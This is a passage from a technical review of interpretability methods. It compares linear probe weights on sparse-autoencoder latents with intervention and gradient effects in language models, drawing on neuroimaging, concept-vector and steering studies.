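One remedy is to repeat the whole selection on several SAEs and report how often each latent, or a close match, is selected. Another is to restrict the probe to latents already shown to be reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues built a dictionary of such latents by pooling latents from several SAEs, keeping those that reappeared most often, and briefly training the result. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. Choosing candidates this way does not use the labels, so it needs no correction for selection, but the intervals and error rates then apply to the new set of candidates.

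## Probe weights compared with interventions on the model, 2025–2026

Even a narrow, valid confidence interval for a latent's population weight does not show whether the network uses the latent. Neuroscientists faced a similar problem years earlier, when they began to interpret the weights of classifiers trained on brain recordings. In a language model, researchers can also change the activations and measure the effects, and two studies from late 2026 compare these effects with probe weights.

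### A channel with a weight but no signal

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give a simple example with two recording channels. Channel 1 picks up the signal of interest $s$ together with a stronger distractor $d$, such as the heartbeat. Channel 2 picks up only the distractor:

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d .$$

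The best linear predictor of $s$ is $x_1 - x_2$, which recovers it exactly. The weights, 1 and −1, are equal in size, although channel 2 contains none of the signal. The second weight is correct as a partial association, because once we know channel 1, we can use channel 2 to find how much of it is heartbeat. Since the prediction has no error, the standard error is zero and the confidence interval for the second weight is the single point −1. Selecting channel 2 with knockoffs would also be correct.

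In another of their examples, two classes differ in their average on channel 1 but not on channel 2, and the noise in the two channels has a correlation of −0.77. The best classifier gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1, partly because channel 2 varies much less. If both channels were rescaled to variance 1, channel 2's weight would still be 43% of channel 1's.

To find out where a signal appears, Haufe and colleagues convert the weight vector $w$ into an activation pattern, which is proportional to $\Sigma w$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the channels. If $s$ has variance 1 and $d$ has variance 4, the first example gives

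$$\Sigma w = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 4 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

which correctly puts the signal in channel 1 only.

For least-squares weights, the pattern $\Sigma w$ lists each candidate's covariance with the target. For a yes-or-no label, it is proportional to the difference between the class averages, which probing studies often use to filter latents. Each entry in a pattern therefore measures something simpler than a weight does, because it depends on only one candidate and the target. In the running example, the population weights are 0.1 and 0, while the pattern is 0.1 and 0.095. Both latents covary with the target, but only the first improves a linear prediction that already uses the other.

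A pattern doesn't show causal use either. Activations can reflect a label in a latent that no later layer reads.

### Patterns vary less than weights

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, compared the stability of probe weights with that of interventions on the model. They recorded activations while a model reasoned step by step, copied them one at a time into a run where the model was prompted for the answer alone, and noted whether it then answered correctly. They trained 150 logistic probes with an L2 penalty, covering 25 tasks, three layers and two models, to predict this outcome from the copied activation.

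Each probe was trained five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and the two least similar versions were compared by cosine similarity (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). The weight vectors had a median similarity of 0.82 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.84 in Qwen 2.5 7B, while the patterns reached 0.99 in both models. A probe's weight vector and its own pattern pointed in quite different directions, with a median cosine similarity of 0.30 in Llama and 0.23 in Qwen.

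The weights are probably less stable than the cosine of 0.82 suggests, because any two versions of a probe share three quarters of their training questions. If each weight vector is a fixed direction plus an average of independent contributions from the questions, a cosine of 0.82 with that much overlap would correspond to about 0.28 between two samples with no questions in common, and 0.99 would correspond to about 0.96. This calculation is rough, and it underestimates the similarity of a typical pair because the reported figures are for the least similar pair of ten.

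Patterns are more stable than weights because estimating them doesn't require separating correlated candidates. In the running example, the standard error is 0.072 for each weight and about 0.022 for each covariance. This stability is useful to someone who wants to know what the activations reflect, but it does not make the pattern a better estimate of the weight.

Stability does not guarantee an effect on the model either. Mehrafarin and Konstas also rotated the model's last activation before it answered, towards a direction built from the average successful and average failed activations. With a separate direction for each question, Llama's accuracy rose from 46% to 85%, but they had built each direction from activations already known to produce the right answer to that question. When they averaged the directions over all the questions in a task, accuracy stayed at 46%.

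### The variance of concept vectors

Researchers studying image classifiers often use concept activation vectors. To find one for stripes, they collect images with stripes and a random set of other images, train a linear classifier to separate the model's activations on the two sets, and take the classifier's weight vector as the direction for stripes. The vector they get depends on which random images they use.

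In work first posted in 2025, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, worked out how large this variation is for logistic regression with an L2 penalty. They hold the concept examples fixed and let the number $N$ of random examples grow. Under mild conditions, the vector $\hat\beta_N$ settles on a limit $\beta_\infty$, and

$$\sqrt N\,(\hat\beta_N - \beta_\infty) \longrightarrow \mathcal N(0, V)$$

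for some covariance matrix $V$. The variance therefore falls in proportion to $1/N$, so ten times as many random examples reduce the standard error by a factor of about 3.2. Experiments on images, tables, text and combinations of images and text agreed with this rate for $N$ between 10 and 300.

The theorem keeps the number of coordinates fixed, so it doesn't cover probes with more candidate coordinates than examples. It also leaves out the variation from the concept examples. A typical concept in one widely used collection has about 50 images, and another set of 50 could lead to a different limit.

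The usual score built on these vectors is the share of images in a class, such as zebras, for which a small step along the vector would raise the model's output for that class. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of this score often stopped falling as more examples were collected, because if the step has no true effect on an image, the estimated effect remains equally likely to be positive or negative. The sharp threshold at zero makes an otherwise well-behaved estimate unreliable, as it does when the lasso sets weights to exactly zero.

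*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) replaces the count of positive signs with a smooth function of the estimated effect. At one of the paper's recommended settings, the score for a single image is the posterior probability that the true effect is positive. For an image with no effect, this reduces the score's variance from 1/4 to 1/12. More data doesn't bring the variance to zero, because the score is then spread evenly between 0 and 1, like a p-value. Reporting the estimated effect with a confidence interval would avoid the problem, since the estimate's variance falls as $1/N$.

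Probe weights can be estimated precisely and still point away from the direction in which a concept changes the activations. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, added artificial concepts to images, such as a printed timestamp on photographs of skin, to compare activations with and without the concept. In every convolutional layer of one network and on all three data sets, the difference between class averages was closer to the true direction of change than the classifier's weights were, although the weights separated the two classes better. The test favors patterns such as this difference, because the true direction is itself a difference in activations, and it does not show how the network uses the concept afterwards.

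### When the label is the model's own output

The earlier argument that data on candidates and labels cannot reveal causal use relied on labels that describe the input text. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that using the model's own output as the target is not enough in general to reveal causal use, even though the later layers then also influence the data.

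Suppose two coordinates of an activation, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are equal on every natural prompt. The later layers might compute $x_1$, $x_2$ or $3x_1 - 2x_2$. All three give the same output on these prompts, so no statistic computed from the activations and outputs can distinguish them. But if a researcher raises $x_1$ by 1 and leaves $x_2$ unchanged, the output changes by 1, 0 or 3, respectively.

If the average edit has a component along a direction in which natural activations never vary, the observed data are compatible with any effect, positive or negative, unless we assume more about the network. Correlations, class averages, probe weights and knockoff statistics all have this limitation.

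It is less clear how often the condition holds in practice. In the experiments that accompany the proof, each group of comparable prompts contained at most eleven prompts, so the observed activations in a group varied in at most ten directions, and nearly all of a typical edit lay outside those directions. A larger sample would cover more directions, and if natural activations vary in every direction, the proposition no longer applies.

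Researchers who have the network itself don't need to infer the effect from observations. They can compute the gradient, which gives the change in output for a tiny change in each coordinate, with one backward pass per prompt. Write $H$ for the activations, $F(H)$ for the output and $\Delta(H)$ for the edit. The first-order effect of the edit is

$$E\big[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\big],$$

which approximates the average intervention effect when the edits are small.

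### Three sources of disagreement

A probe also implies a prediction, namely its weight multiplied by the average change that the edit makes to its input. Guo and colleagues show that the gap between this prediction and the first-order effect is exactly

$$\text{slope error} + \text{omitted-variable term} - \text{edit–gradient covariance}.$$

- The slope error (they call it the Stein residual) arises when the probe's slope across prompts differs from the model's average gradient. It is zero if the output is a linear function of the activations or if the activations are normally distributed.
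- The omitted-variable term arises when other parts of the activation usually move together with the probe's input, but the edit leaves them alone. With two equal coordinates and an output of $x_2$, a probe on $x_1$ has a weight of 1, although editing $x_1$ has no effect.
- The edit–gradient covariance arises when the edit is larger on the prompts where the model is more sensitive. It is zero for steering, which adds the same vector on every prompt, but often not for ablation, which sets a latent to zero and so changes only the prompts where the latent is active.

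A latent that is active on few prompts can produce both the first and the last of these. Suppose a latent is 1 on 10% of prompts and 0 on the rest, and the output is the square of its value. The probe's slope is 1, but the average gradient is only 0.2, because the gradient is 2 when the latent is active and 0 otherwise. Ablating the latent lowers the average output by 0.1. The probe's prediction of this change is correct, while the first-order effect is −0.2, twice the true change. The gap of 0.1 is the slope error, −0.08, minus the covariance, −0.18.

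The probe predicts the effect of ablation well here because ablation moves the latent to a value it often has anyway, and because no other candidate matters. Gradients therefore do not always predict the effects of large edits better than probe weights do, and only experiments can show which errors are largest in real models.

### Tests on four language models

Guo and colleagues compared the two predictions in GPT-2, two sizes of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, using an SAE at one layer of each. Their eleven tasks included naming capital cities, finding antonyms and adding numbers, and the target was the log-probability of the right answer. They used 7,063 prompts to choose latents and another 1,755 to measure effects.

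The table gives the median size of the first-order effect relative to the probe weight, for a step of the same length. The last two columns show how often each method predicted the right sign when ablating a single latent had any effect.

| Model | First-order effect relative to probe weight | Right sign, gradients | Right sign, probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% |
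| Gemma 2 9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% |

For latents selected by the size of their probe weights, the median weight was 130 to 400 times the measured effect of a small steering step. A latent's probe weight includes the influence of everything that normally varies with that latent, whereas steering moves the model's activations only along the latent's direction.

The probes predicted the correct sign 17% to 35% of the time, while random guessing would be right half the time. A prediction of zero counted as wrong, and the probes predicted no change for latents active only on earlier tokens because they read only the last token of the prompt. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, about a third of the selected latents had a clear first-order effect but a probe prediction of zero or nearly zero. The sign test therefore partly compares a method that takes account of every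 token with one that reads only the last. Probes on averages over all tokens mostly avoided this problem, but they still overstated the effects overall.

Gradients are almost guaranteed to predict the effects of small steps, because a gradient is by definition the effect of a very small step, so the ablation results are more informative. For larger steps, up to a latent's highest observed activation, the gradient still nearly always gave the right sign. At five times that maximum, the measured effect usually differed from the prediction by more than half.

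In one of their examples, Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent that an observational importance method ranked first barely changed this probability, while ablating the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. They chose this example after seeing the results, so it shows that the ranking and the ablation effects can disagree, but not how often they do.

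The de-sparsified lasso is meant for slightly different probes. Each probe here has a single candidate latent, so its weight is a submodel weight, and including the other latents would remove some of the omitted-variable term. The researchers also fitted the probes within groups of three to eleven prompts, which makes the estimates noisy and tends to inflate their absolute size. They report reaching the same qualitative conclusion after allowing for sampling noise. A confidence interval from so few prompts would be very wide, which would at least have been a reason not to trust the weights.

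### Accurate probes that do not steer

Emneby and colleagues asked whether the penalty used to fit a probe affects the probe's causal relevance. Their first experiment used a small transformer trained on sequences from an artificial process with three hidden states. To predict the next symbol well, a network has to keep track of the probability of each state, and linear probes can read these probabilities from its activations almost perfectly. In the second, they probed Llama-2-7B for the birth years of 8,000 people.

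They compared three ways of finding a direction: least squares, ridge regression (which adds an L2 penalty), and distributed alignment search. The last does not optimize prediction but searches directly for the direction along which interventions have the intended effect. In the table, probe loss is the mean squared error in reading the property. Intervention loss is the mean squared error of the network's output after an edit that should change that output to a known value. The losses are not comparable between the two networks.

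| Network | Method | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Angle to intervention-trained direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Least squares | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
| Small transformer | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 28.9° |
| Small transformer | Intervention-trained | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
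| Llama-2-7B | Intervention-trained | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

The least-squares probes predicted the property most accurately, but editing the activations along their directions had almost no effect. For Llama, the loss was 13.7 with or without the intervention.

The reason is easiest to see along the principal directions of the activations, which are uncorrelated with one another. With a ridge penalty $\kappa$, the weight on a direction $v$ is

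$$w_v = \frac{\operatorname{cov}_v}{\sigma_v^2 + \kappa},$$

where $\operatorname{cov}_v$ is the direction's covariance with the target and $\sigma_v^2$ is its variance. Suppose one direction has variance 4 and covariance 1, another has variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001, and the target has variance 1. The first explains 25% of the target's variance and the second explains 1%. Least squares gives them weights of 0.25 and 10, so the weight vector points almost entirely along the second. With $\kappa = 0.01$, the weights are 0.25 and 0.10, and the vector lies within 22 degrees of the first direction.

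As the penalty grows, the ridge weights become proportional to the covariances, so the weight vector turns into the activation pattern. The results therefore fit the distinction Haufe and colleagues drew. For Llama, however, interventions worked best at an intermediate penalty and got worse beyond it, so the pattern was not the best direction.

The least-squares directions failed partly because the edits along them were small. In Llama, the variance along the least-squares direction was 0.021, compared with 3.8 for the ridge direction. The intervention copied the value along each direction from one person's activation to another's, so a typical edit was about 13 times smaller for least squares. The experiment shows that natural variation along the least-squares direction hardly affects the output, but not what a larger edit would do.

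Emneby and colleagues tried about a dozen ridge penalties and chose the one with the lowest intervention loss, so the chosen probe was likely to have some success on that test. Its close agreement with the intervention-trained direction is stronger evidence, because each ridge probe was fitted only to predict. Choosing the penalty by held-out prediction, the usual method, would not have helped with the small transformer, because even on held-out sequences the least-squares probe had less than a tenth of the ridge probe's error.

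### What this implies for a corrected weight

The data for the small transformer contain every possible sequence of one to eight symbols, weighted by its probability. They are the whole population, so the least-squares weights are the population weights, and sampling error can't explain why they fail to steer the network. This suggests that a correct confidence interval could be narrow even when the weight it covers barely affects the output. The de-sparsified lasso might even give a worse steering direction, because it removes the lasso's shrinkage and so estimates the unpenalised weights, which did worst here. This is an inference, as neither Guo and colleagues nor Emneby and colleagues tested the de-sparsified lasso.

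The small transformer is also an extreme case. A single direction with a variance of about $10^{-18}$ accounts for 91.5% of the squared weight in its least-squares probe. That variance is probably rounding error in a constant direction, and the theory of the de-sparsified lasso excludes candidates this close to redundant. With a realistic sample, the interval for that direction's weight would probably be very wide.

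Sampling error matters much more in Llama. The least-squares probe's loss rose from 0.05 on its training examples to 0.38 on held-out ones, while the ridge probe's hardly changed. Of the 4,096 principal directions, 3,976 had a covariance with birth year within three standard errors of zero. Confidence intervals would have shown that most of the weights on these directions were indistinguishable from zero, but not which of the other directions the model uses.

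The result may not apply directly to sparse probes on SAE latents. Emneby and colleagues edited activations along the combined weight vector, whereas researchers with a short list of latents usually edit each latent along its own direction. The size of a latent's weight then does not affect the direction of the edit.

### When the weight is the right target

When the aim is prediction, as it often is, the weight is what matters. Haufe and colleagues contrast a surgeon, who needs to know which brain tissue supports a function, with a communication device for a paralysed patient, which only has to read the patient's intention accurately. In the two-channel example, removing channel 2 because it contains no signal would ruin the device, since channel 1 alone explains only 20% of the signal's variance.

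The same holds for a probe that monitors a deployed language model for deception or misuse. An auditor needs the fitted weights to explain an alarm, and the population weight and its interval to judge whether the monitor would still rely on a latent after retraining on new examples. Neither task depends on whether the language model itself uses the latent. The weight can even reveal a weakness that a pattern would hide. The device would fail if the heartbeat stopped appearing in channel 2, and only the weight of −1 shows this dependence.

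### Problems with interventions

Interventions can also mislead. Aleksandar Makelov and others warn that an edit may push activations to values that never occur naturally and so activate pathways the network does not normally use. Emneby and colleagues, who cite this warning, reduced the risk by copying values that occurred in other inputs. But a value that is normal on its own may still be unusual in combination with the rest of the activation.

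In the example of two equal coordinates, raising one without the other creates a state that no natural prompt produces, and the three possible networks differ only in such states. The intervention correctly measures what the network would do in those states, but the combined effect of changing both coordinates may be more relevant to someone who wants to know how the network behaves on ordinary text.

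Intervention effects also vary from one sample of prompts to another, as they did in the experiments on suppressing hallucination neurons. An interval is simpler to construct for an average effect than for a probe weight, because researchers can measure the effect on each prompt and average the results. With enough independent prompts, the usual standard error of an average is sufficient, with no need for a sparsity assumption or nodewise regression. A researcher who reports only the largest of many effects still needs fresh prompts or wider intervals to account for selection.
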